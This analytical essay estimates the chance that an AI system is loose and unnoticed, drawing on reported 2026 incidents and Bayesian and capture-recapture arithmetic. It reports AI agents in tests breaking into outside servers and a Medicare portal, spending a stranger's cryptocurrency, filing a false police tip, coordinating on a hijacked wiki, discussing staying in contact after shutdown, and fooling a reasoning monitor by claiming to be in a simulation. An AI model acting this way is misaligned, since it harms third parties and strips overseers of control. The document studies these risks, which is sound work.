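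Krueger's question of whether the model's weights left OpenAI's servers has only a partial answer, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how far the security breach went. Their report does describe the agents as trying to fool the program they believed was scoring their tests. A copy of the weights would not have helped much with that.

The German-language wiki came to light later, though the activity started earlier. Nairametrics, a Nigerian business site, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for programmers, from the spring onwards and used it as a message board. A moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents replaced them. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while looking for unauthorised agents on the internet. According to two people Reuters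 cited, OpenAI had known for weeks and said nothing. Nobody has published the number of agents, and the number of accounts doesn't settle it, because one agent can open many accounts and many agents can share one. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI. Some messages were about staying in contact after a shutdown, which at least implies that OpenAI could shut the agents down.

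ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that independent investigators traced OpenAI's agents to ten more such sites, including a chemistry teacher's website and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. The agents had left comments and edits on pages that were open to anyone, which is closer to spam than to hacking.

Less is publicly known about the Australian Medicare portal breach. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the data portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) describes it as one of several cases in which OpenAI's agents entered outside databases after failing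 to complete a task. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company was reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. A company can stop an agent in its own training or evaluation run if it is monitoring the run.

Anthropic disclosed three of its four cases on 30 July, after scanning 141,000 test transcripts. These three took place between April and July and involved three companies, two of which had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. The scan missed the earliest case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. In that case, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made the target of a hacking exercise unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. The model then broke into someone else's machine and continued until it reached the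 limit on how much text it could process.

| Case | Began | Who noticed, and when | Agents | Could the developer stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | One model | Yes, but the run ended only when its budget ran out |
| OpenAI, German-language wiki | Spring | A moderator was deleting pages by June; outside researchers identified the agents in late August, some weeks after OpenAI | Unknown | Probably |
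| Anthropic, three companies | April to July | Anthropic, by 30 July | Not published | Nothing suggests otherwise |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Messages in May, attack from about 10 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 in the attack | Yes, but OpenAI had not traced the attack to its agents |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September | One | Probably |

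Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model altered another company's systems during a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, during testing, tried to trick real people into adding malicious code to a software project. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in one week in September, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. None of the published cases shows a system that its developer could not stop.

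The developers often didn't know about these agents. An agent that its developer could stop but hasn't noticed counts as out of bounds rather than loose, even though it carries on much as a loose one would. The estimate set out earlier multiplies the chance that a system is loose by the chance that a loose system has gone unseen, so if "loose" already included "unseen", the estimate would count the same fact twice. How long such agents went unnoticed is instead evidence about the chance of detection.

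The January run also shows why the distinction matters in practice. Nobody was paying attention, but the run stopped because Anthropic had set a limit in advance. A loose system would be using resources that no developer had limited.

### Models nobody can recall, and agents that criminals run

People also call open-weight models "loose". After publishing a model's weights, a developer can withdraw the download but not the copies on other people's machines, and users can remove whatever safeguards the developer trained into the model. Dangerous systems are certainly loose already in this sense. For example, anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.3, the model behind the Firefox attacks.

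Each copy still has somebody running it, though, and that person can switch it off. The developer can no longer recall the model, but no copy has escaped its user. A victim may not care about the difference. Furze (2026) says in *Rogue AI* that the summer's incidents should worry people because none of them involved a rogue AI. In one, a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. But the difference matters a lot in assessing the claim that a dangerous system is already loose. If the claim means only that nobody can recall a model, it is true and needs no argument from diffusion, but it concerns models about half a year behind the best ones.

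Agents launched by criminals come closer to the strict sense. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes one that the security company Symantec reported in October 2026, after catching it that summer with a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers. The agent was built to find poorly protected AI systems, take them over, steal data and mine cryptocurrency. Its operators had authorised it to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, and the victims paid for the computing. Symantec saw signs that it was designed to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next". The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the study, but Symantec doesn't say how many attackers were behind them or how many victims the agent took over, so the requests can't be read as a count of agents.

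This agent probably wasn't loose either, as the people who built it could presumably have stopped it. It also ran on other people's AI services, and the owner of each service could cut it off by cancelling a stolen key or closing an exposed connection. But no single owner could see the whole campaign. If the criminals had been arrested, or had lost interest, the agent might have carried on for as long as it kept finding new victims. Ordinary malicious software has for years kept running after its makers stopped controlling it. Conficker, a worm released in 2008, was still turning up on computers more than ten years later, long after anybody had last sent it instructions.

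### The argument over the word "rogue"

Critics of the word "rogue" mostly accept the facts of the 2026 incidents but object that the word shifts the blame. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, an Associated Press story, the Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra says that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that "the security of those sandboxes was extremely lax." Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face attack negligence. A cyber security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* points out that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some of its normal controls and then underestimated the models. In the Homeland Security Newswire piece, a scholar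 of technology law thinks the word leaves readers believing that the companies could have done little.

Wijk and colleagues found much to support this view. The test's makers estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and some agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days. Misra says that training had rewarded the agents for communicating with one another. An OpenAI researcher similarly told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but testing that explanation was outside the investigators' remit.

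Higgins goes further and argues that the agents weren't restricted from breaking into outside servers at all. He may be right about the cases he discusses, which OpenAI disclosed in September, but his argument doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack. There the agents had instructions to use one specified method, and OpenAI had meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, and according to the investigators they did so even though they recognised in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical.

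The other camp sees the incidents as steps towards an escape. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, says an agent that bends rules to reach its goal could arrange to run on computers that its developer doesn't control, by paying for them or by using them without the owner's knowledge. Cotra, one of the three investigators, expects that agents will soon be able to establish a rogue deployment, in which they would run without their developer's permission.

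Both camps can be right, because Misra is explaining why the agents broke out and Aguirre is asking what an agent could do once it has. Aguirre's scenario doesn't need a system that wants freedom. An agent chasing a test score could acquire outside computing because it helped with the task, which is why OpenAI's agents acquired outside login details. Those agents took a small step in that direction when they used the account of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, to reach the internet more easily. For a time, part of their work ran on computers that someone else was paying for, though the model itself stayed with OpenAI.

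If lax security is the main cause of break-outs, they should become rare as companies build better test environments, even while models improve. If capability is the main cause, each new generation should find weaknesses in environments that contained the previous one. The 2026 incidents don't show which is the main cause, because they combined some of the most capable models yet with environments that their developers now admit were badly secured.

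### What a system would need to keep running

A system can stay loose only if it has somewhere to run and a way to cover the cost, and if nobody who knows about it can shut it down.

Sceptics focus on computing power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Associated Press story that today's strongest models need massive data centres just to run, and that few places could host them. He adds in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that advanced chips are in short supply, governments restrict their export, and an AI system would need human help to get many more of them. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas thinks the same shortage limits criminals.

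This argument is strong for the best models but weaker for the rest, since models that fit on a home graphics card trail the best by only about a year. *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026) reports research by Anthropic that points the same way, warning that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap, badly secured internet-connected devices. This is a warning about the future, and a model that fits on such a device would be much less capable than a frontier model. A loose system comparable to the current leaders would still need the kind of hardware that people keep track of.

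The system, or someone acting for it, can earn or steal enough money to rent computers, or it can use computers whose owners don't notice the extra load. Symantec's criminal agent used victims' accounts, and the more it took from each account, the more likely the owner was to look at the bill.

The third requirement is the hardest to judge. The owner of the machine, the cloud company, the network provider and the police can usually each stop a program. Misra tells CBS News that the internet's variety protects it from a takeover, because it has no central switch and no single operating system to compromise. But without a central switch, nobody could turn off a loose system everywhere at once, which makes it harder to remove. Thickstun imagines a model that people keep shutting down in one country while it reappears in another. He calls this unrealistic for now, and says he would find it more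 plausible if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems.

### Species that arrive and species that stay

In *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (TIME, 2026), Perrigo suggests that the Hugging Face attack may be a sign of an AI escape to come. Most species that people carry to a new country never establish themselves there. In the 1990s the British ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter described this pattern with the tens rule: about one imported species in ten appears in the wild, about one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and about one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. By "about one in ten" they meant 5% to 20%. Multiplying the three rates gives about one pest for every thousand species imported.

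The tens rule has held up poorly. Williamson and Fitter already knew of exceptions, such as birds in Hawaii and insects released to control pests. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found that, among freshwater fish, mammals and birds introduced between Europe and North America, about half of the species established themselves and about half of those went on to spread. About one in four therefore completed both steps, compared with one in a hundred under the tens rule. A later review by Jeschke and Petr Pyšek put the rate at about a quarter per step for plants and invertebrates. Even these rates may be too high, since an introduction that fails quickly often leaves no record.

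Ecologists have had more success with the finding that the number of individuals released, and the number of releases, strongly affect whether a species establishes itself. A simple model shows why, and it applies to copies of a program as well as to animals. Suppose each copy starts new ones at an average rate b, and people shut copies down at an average rate d. If b is no greater than d, the copies eventually die out. If b is greater, a line that begins with k copies still dies out with probability

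(d/b)^k.

When b is only 10% higher than d, a single copy has a 9% chance of founding a lasting population, and ten copies have a 61% chance. When b is twice d, the chances are 50% and 99.9%. The model assumes that copies succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for software because someone who finds one copy learns how to recognise the others, and copies that depend on the same stolen account all stop when its owner closes it.

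For the AI systems of 2026, b outside a developer's control is zero, as far as anyone has shown. An agent that sends commands to the internet while its weights stay on their original servers hasn't been released in the ecologists' sense, so the Hugging Face agents don't count as a failed introduction. Open-weight models are closer to imported garden plants, which live under somebody's care and only sometimes escape. Suppose there have been thirty capable open-weight models. If a tenth of them got out of their users' control and a tenth of those established themselves, the chance that none would have become established by now is 74%. If half of the models that got out established themselves, as with the fish, mammals and birds, the chance is still 21%. The absence of any known established model is therefore compatible with either rate, and how informative it is depends on how likely somebody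 would have been to notice one.

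## How much the absence of a sighting tells us

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the lack of any known loose AI system should reassure people.

Let L be the chance that a system is loose, judged before considering whether anyone has seen one, and let D be the detection probability. A loose system goes unseen with probability 1 − D. If no system is loose, there is nothing to see. The chance that a system is loose, given that nobody has seen one, is therefore

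L(1 − D) / [L(1 − D) + (1 − L)].

Suppose the chance that a system is loose (L) is 20%, and the chance that somebody would have noticed a loose system (D) is 50%. Out of 100 such situations, 80 contain no loose system, 10 contain one that somebody has noticed, and 10 contain one that nobody has. If there has been no sighting, we can rule out the 10 where somebody noticed. A system is loose in 10 of the remaining 90, or 11%. If D is 90%, only 2 of the 20 loose systems go unnoticed, and the chance falls to 2 in 82, or 2.4%.

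| Detection probability | Chance after silence, starting from 2% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% | 78% |
| 33% | 1.3% | 14% | 73% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 11% | 67% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 3.8% |

The expression L(1 − D) is the three-factor estimate given earlier, where L is the chance that a comparable system exists multiplied by the chance that it is loose if it does. Dividing by the chance of silence accounts for the absence of a sighting. This raises the estimate only from 10% to 11% when L is 20%, but from 40% to 67% when L is 80%.

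The absence of a sighting is stronger evidence against many loose systems than against one. If five are loose and each has an independent 50% chance of being noticed, all five go unnoticed only about 3% of the time. But the chances are probably not independent for copies of one program, since whatever hides one copy is likely to hide the others.

### Hidden programmes that governments misjudged

Nobody has a record of loose AI systems from which to calculate D. But governments have long tried to find out whether rivals had secret weapons programmes, and in four well-known cases the truth came out later.

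| Programme | What officials believed | What was true | How long the error lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | From 1939, that Germany might be ahead | The German army gave up on a wartime bomb in early 1942 | More than two and a half years, until November 1944 |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | In July 1949, that a bomb was possible by mid-1950 and most likely by mid-1953 | The first test was on 29 August 1949 | The likeliest date was four years late; the correction came within weeks of the test |
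| Soviet biological weapons | That the Soviet Union was probably breaking the 1972 treaty, on a modest scale | Tens of thousands of people worked on them at dozens of sites | About 15 years, until a defector described the programme in 1989 |
| Iraqi weapons | In October 2002, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles and stopped its nuclear programme in 1991 | Nearly two years after the estimate, until September 2004 |

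During the war, the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had left Germany and worked on the British bomb project, checked the lecture lists of German universities for signs of a German bomb project. Most of the leading physicists were teaching their usual courses in their usual places. A project as large as the American one would have emptied those departments, so the lists were evidence against it. American officers wanted firmer proof and sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one.

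American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet bomb. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, even though an American weather plane carrying filters had picked up radioactive dust from the explosion within five days. The probability of detection was low for the programme but high for the test, because a nuclear explosion leaves traces in the air, unlike design work.

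The Soviet biological weapons programme did produce a sighting in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that believable. Outsiders learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

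In Iraq, inspectors could search sites in person. United Nations teams returned in November 2002 and made more than 700 inspections without finding stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the American-led search that followed found none either.

These cases illustrate the possible errors, but they aren't a representative sample. Historians remember them because the mistakes were large and had serious consequences, while a correct guess about a rival's laboratory rarely becomes famous. A programme that nobody has discovered can't appear in the table. So we can't tell from two high estimates and two low ones which error is more common.

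Captured papers, radioactive dust, the defector Pasechnik and inspectors on the ground each settled a question that analysts had failed to settle from a distance. A company hiding an AI system from the public has employees who could come forward as Pasechnik did. A loose system has no such employees, so people would have to notice its traffic, its use of computers or the damage it did.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

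The AI agents that acted out of bounds in 2026 provide closer evidence, because for several of them we now know at least roughly when the behavior started and when it was discovered.

| Case | Began | Somebody recognised it | Delay | Who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | About 10 July | By 16 July | Up to a week | The victim |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks | OpenAI |
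| Message board in OpenAI's software store | 12 May | 19 July | 10 weeks | OpenAI |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 10 weeks | Anthropic |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | 10 to 14 weeks | OpenAI |
| Earliest of the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Anthropic |

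*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the wallet case. During a test, an OpenAI model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet on the internet and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the police tip case, a Claude model submitted a false report about an unsolved murder while practising on randomly selected websites.

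The median delay in the table is about ten weeks. If the chance of discovery stays constant from week to week, a median of ten weeks means that somebody notices an incident with probability

1 − 2^(−t/10)

within t weeks. That is 24% after four weeks, 50% after ten and 84% after six months. The date on which a loose system got out is also unknown. If it could equally well have been any day in the past six months, the average detection probability is 54%. If it could have been any day in the past year, the average is 73%. Starting from a 20% chance that a system is loose, silence would lower that to about 10% in the first case and 6% in the second.

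These figures are probably too high for a loose system, because developers made most of the discoveries by reading their own logs, and a loose system would not be writing logs for them to read. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April because nobody had looked.

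Detection by outsiders is a better guide. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company itself detected the attack and analysed it largely with its own AI tools. But that attack was conspicuous, as Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

The people affected by quieter activity mostly didn't notice it. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia is investigating why government systems failed to detect the agent. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times) reports that a filter marked the message to the Philadelphia police as spam, so no investigator saw it. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed a malicious package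 that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, but this took about an hour, and by then 15 real systems had run the package. Nobody traced it to an AI model until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts.

Of the six affected organisations whose response is public, two noticed the activity. Hugging Face worked out by itself that AI agents were behind the attack. A moderator at the German-language wiki deleted the agents' pages, and outside researchers later identified who had written them. The Australian government, the Philadelphia police and the two companies did not notice. One in three is a crude figure based on a few cases, but it is a reasonable low estimate of D for a system that does little to draw attention. If D is 33%, the absence of a sighting lowers a 20% chance that such a system exists only to 14%. A loose frontier model would probably be easier to spot than these agents, since it would also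 need a large amount of somebody's computing power for as long as it ran.

People can notice something strange without understanding it. OpenAI says one of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled an outage in July didn't know how significant the board was. The tests resumed a few days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

A sighting also has to become public before others can count it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* says that OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August and reported it on 10 September, to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) says that OpenAI made its statement on the wiki just after Reuters published its own story about it. If a loose system had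 a 70% chance of being noticed, and whoever noticed it had a 70% chance of saying so, the public should use a D of 49%.

Like the lags between AI models, the delays in the table leave out cases that are still open. OpenAI is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Of the 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page in mid-October, most happened in May or June. OpenAI's new controls may be working, since it has cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and now monitors all of that activity. The autumn's incidents may also not have come to light yet. The latest one listed, from 6 October, was on the page within ten days. That is encouraging, but any incidents from the same period that take longer to discover would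 not be listed yet.

### What two searches can say about a third group

We need a second, independent search to estimate how much the first one missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose one search finds n1 incidents, another finds n2, and m incidents are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the first should have found the same share of the second list as of all N incidents that happened. So m/n2 equals n1/N, and

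N = n1 · n2 / m.

Suppose developers reading logs find 20 incidents and outside researchers find 15, with 10 on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 incidents. The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so both searches missed about five. The overlap also gives a detection probability for each search. The developers found 10 of the researchers' 15, or 67%, and the researchers found 10 of the developers' 20, or 50%.

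With lists this short, the estimate is rough. If the overlap were 12 instead of 10, the estimated total would be 25, with two incidents unseen. If it were 8, the total would be about 38, with about ten unseen.

Anthropic has searched its records twice, so the formula seems to apply. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. Anthropic says a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same three and the January case, but nothing else as severe. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that no serious incident remains undetected.

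But the scans weren't independent. Anthropic ran both, used AI for much of the searching in both, and designed the wider one after it knew about the fourth incident. The first scan had missed the January case because its transcripts weren't among those searched. The wider scan largely fixed that problem, so its result makes it unlikely that Anthropic's records contain many similar break-ins. It is weaker evidence about incidents that an AI reviewer would read and misjudge.

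Anthropic found an example of such a misjudgement when it tested new monitoring programs on the old incidents. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. A second monitor that relied on the same reasoning would probably have missed it too.

The formula's estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same incidents. Suppose there were 30 incidents, 20 loud and 10 quiet, and each search finds 90% of the loud ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. Each search finds 19 incidents on average, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula then gives about 22, which is close to the number the two searches found together, although eight more exist. A nearly complete overlap can mean that both searches found nearly everything, or that both missed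 the same incidents.

Searches that look in different places have the opposite problem. If one team reads only company logs and another reads only public websites, they may find few of the same incidents because each team can't see most of what the other sees. The formula then greatly overestimates the total number of incidents.

Published catalogues don't fix either problem if they draw on the same sources. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases that an AI agent found in public documents, 21 of them in Anthropic's reports on its own models and three in an OpenAI blog post. Comparing that list with the developers' lists would show almost perfect overlap and no unseen cases, because the developers supplied the entries.

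Researchers could also repeat the search later with better tools. EleutherAI recommends applying new audits to old AI models and counting how much of the misbehaviour the original audits caught. Its mathematical model of how well people can oversee AI predicts that newer audits of the same AI model will find more misbehaviour, and the group finds support for this in Anthropic's published reports. If later audits stop finding more, that suggests the searches are approaching the true total, although the group acknowledges that a capable enough deceiver could produce the same pattern.

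No version of the method can count a system that stays hidden from every search. Ten loose systems with no chance of appearing on either list would not change n1, n2, m or the estimate. Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the four cases Anthropic assessed, so these incidents don't show how well either search would find an agent that did.

### Silence as proof of hiding

Some people argue that a sufficiently capable system would hide, and that possibility weakens the inference from silence. If a loose system would never be seen (D = 0), a 20% chance that one exists stays at 20%. Silence can't raise that chance, because it is never more likely with a loose system than without one.

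Most people who worry about a hidden system should be unsure how well it hides, and Bayes' rule can account for that uncertainty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is loose, a 10% chance that a loose system hides perfectly, and an 80% chance that people notice a loose system that doesn't. If nobody has noticed one, the chance that any system is loose falls from 20% to 6.5%, while the chance that a perfectly hidden one is loose rises from 2% to 2.3%. Perfectly hidden systems then account for 36% of the remaining chance that a system is loose, up from 10%. Someone who goes from 2% to near certainty that a hidden system exists because nobody has seen one has made a mistake.

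American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq. In 1991 inspectors had found a nuclear programme much further along than foreign intelligence agencies had thought, and analysts became wary of being fooled again. By 2002 they tended to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things, reasoning that a US presidential commission criticised in 2005. By Bayes' rule, absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever the search had any chance of succeeding, contrary to what Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, said in 2002. The strength of that evidence depends on D.

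Silence can be evidence of a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and that well-known researchers in the field were no longer publishing. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and he was right. His inference worked because those physicists would normally have kept publishing, so their silence was unlikely unless someone had a reason to impose it. When a company suddenly stops publishing its research, that is a similar clue that it has something to protect. But no one expects regular reports of loose AI systems when none exist, so the absence of reports isn't suspicious.

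A claim that is consistent with every possible observation can't be tested. To make the claim that a hidden system exists testable, its supporters have to name something detectable the system would do, such as using a certain amount of computing power or stealing login details. The more it does, the more traces it leaves. A system that does none of these things would be very hard to find, but it also wouldn't be doing any harm yet.

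EleutherAI's model gives some reason to expect traces even from AI systems that undermine their own monitoring. In its simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, although deception weakens the signal. But EleutherAI also finds that every good outcome has a bad counterpart that looks almost the same at first. The model has many uncertain parameters, and EleutherAI calls it a proof of concept, so these results support treating the absence of a sighting as weak evidence rather than none.

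### What survivors can report

A harder objection is that if a loose AI system had already killed everyone, nobody would be here to report it. The physicist Milan Ćirković, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. "Anthropic" here refers to human observers, not the company. They were mainly writing about disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate from the geological record.

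Let P be the chance that a disaster has happened and Q the chance that anyone survives it. Survivors find the disaster in their past with probability

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This is the formula for silence with Q in place of 1 − D. With P at 20% and Q at 10%, it again gives 2.4%, so a disaster with a 20% chance of happening would appear in only about 2.4% of survivors' histories. Survivors who estimated the risk by counting past disasters would put it about eight times too low. As Q approaches zero, survivors cannot learn the true risk from the record of past disasters, however long it is.

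Critics doubt that survivors should ignore their own survival. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. It seems much more reasonable for the prisoner to suspect that they missed on purpose than to dismiss the question because a dead prisoner couldn't ask it. Teruji Thomas similarly argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow doesn't bias estimates of catastrophic risk, because survival is itself evidence that the risk was low.

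The two sides can reach very different probabilities. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe or so dangerous that humanity had only a 10% chance of lasting until now. Someone who counts survival as evidence would lower the probability of the dangerous world from 50% to about 9%. Someone who thinks survival isn't evidence, because only survivors can ask the question, would leave it at 50%. They disagree about whether a person's own existence can be evidence, which philosophers haven't settled.

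The disagreement matters much less for an AI system that might be loose today. The shadow is large only when the disaster would probably have left no survivors, and nobody has a good reason to think a disaster caused by the systems available in 2026 would do that. If the chance of surviving the event (Q) is 99%, survivors would see an event with a 20% probability 19.8% of the time, so their estimate would be almost exactly right. The shadow applies more to the argument that future systems are safe because no earlier one has killed everybody.

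Disasters that don't kill everyone also leave witnesses. If five systems were loose and each independently had a 10% chance of killing everyone, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did, and people would still be alive with five systems to find.

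## Putting the estimate together, and why forecasters struggle with it

We can now assign values to the three factors and multiply them to estimate the chance that a comparable system exists elsewhere, is loose and has gone unnoticed. The table shows this calculation for a cautious reading of the evidence and for a worried one. Both sets of inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities and a reasonable person could choose others.

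| Factor | Cautious | Worried | Worried ÷ cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparable system exists elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| One is loose, if it exists | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Nobody has noticed, if it is loose | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| All three | 0.015% | 3.6% | 240 |

The cautious answer is about one in 6,700 and the worried one about one in 28.

Some evidence supports the first and last inputs. A 30% chance suits a system that was finished a few months ago or never announced, and 90% suits a public one that rivals have had most of a year to match. The chances of going unnoticed correspond to detection probabilities of 50% and 20%, on either side of the one-in-three figure from the 2026 incidents. Hardly any evidence supports the middle input. No published incident involved a system that its developer couldn't stop, and that short record fits a 0.1% chance about as well as a 5% one.

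Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters. The cautious estimate is 0.015%. Using the worried figure for existence raises it to 0.045%, using the worried figure for going unnoticed raises it to 0.024%, and using the worried figure for looseness raises it to 0.75%. Even proof that a second system exists would raise the cautious estimate only to 0.05%. The historical evidence from multiple discoveries, the nuclear record and the lags between AI models mainly helps estimate existence, which is not the main source of uncertainty.

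For Krueger's question about OpenAI's own model, where the first factor is one, the other two inputs give between 0.05% and 4%.

Someone who finds both cases equally believable should average their estimates, which gives 1.8%. The cautious case contributes almost nothing to that average. Forecasters who combine several people's opinions often use the geometric mean instead. Here that is the square root of the product of the two estimates, or 0.23%, about an eighth of the average.

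### Why the inputs are hard to pin down

Even the chance that a second system exists depends on the reference class. The next table shows how often, in four sets of past cases, a second group had a comparable result within a year of the first.

| Past cases | Chance of a second within a year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scientific results | About 3% |
| Famous discoveries | About 11% |
| Six technologies the superpowers raced for | 50% |
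| Leading AI models since 2025 | Close to 100%, since all eight measured lags were under a year |

These figures differ more than thirtyfold. The estimate uses a narrower range, 30% to 90%, because the top two rows, drawn from ordinary science and from a time when news travelled slowly, are too low for a public AI system. This is a judgement, and someone considering a secret government project, whose rivals have nothing to copy, could reasonably keep a lower figure.

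Choosing a base rate is harder for looseness, because candidates such as imported species and computer worms can already reproduce without help. Somewhere between one in a hundred and one in four imported species went on to spread, and some worms have kept running for a decade after their makers lost interest. Nobody has shown that an AI system can keep copies of itself running against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, and a forecaster who borrows a rate from either comparison assumes that it can.

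Definitions cause as much trouble as reference classes. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was comparable to the leading models in overall ranking but not at attacking browsers. People also disagree about which events count as a loss of control. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI lost control of a big chunk of its own computing infrastructure in the Hugging Face case. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Russell therefore counts at least one case already, though no event had met Sourbut's definition of a full escape when he wrote in October.

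A question on a play-money prediction market, *AI Warning Signs*, gives a usable definition. It asks whether an AI system will copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030 without relying on continued human control. In early 2025 its few traders put the chance at 82%, which is 29% a year if the risk is constant. At that rate, there would be about an even chance of no such event in the first two years, so the lack of a known case so far is only weak evidence against the estimate. A drawback of the precise wording is that it excludes a system loose on one rented server.

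Forecasters also don't know when a system became feasible or when somebody finished it. Suppose an outside follower needs between four and eight months to match a leading system, with all lags in that range equally likely. If the leader is equally likely to have finished on any day in the past year, there is a 50% chance that a follower has matched it by now. If the leader is equally likely to have finished on any day in the past six months, the chance is 8%. The leading companies match one another faster than this, which raises both figures. But outsiders usually learn the finishing date late or never, so they can't tell which figure applies.

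Dependence between groups affects the count of past incidents as well as the at-least-one formula. Hindustan Times lists four companies whose models got out of tests or acted online without permission between April and August 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. Anthropic and Meta had both used an outside security lab called Irregular, which gave their models internet access by mistake. Transformer traces one of OpenAI's incidents to Irregular too. One contractor therefore accounts for incidents at three of the four companies, and correcting its set-up should remove that cause for all three.

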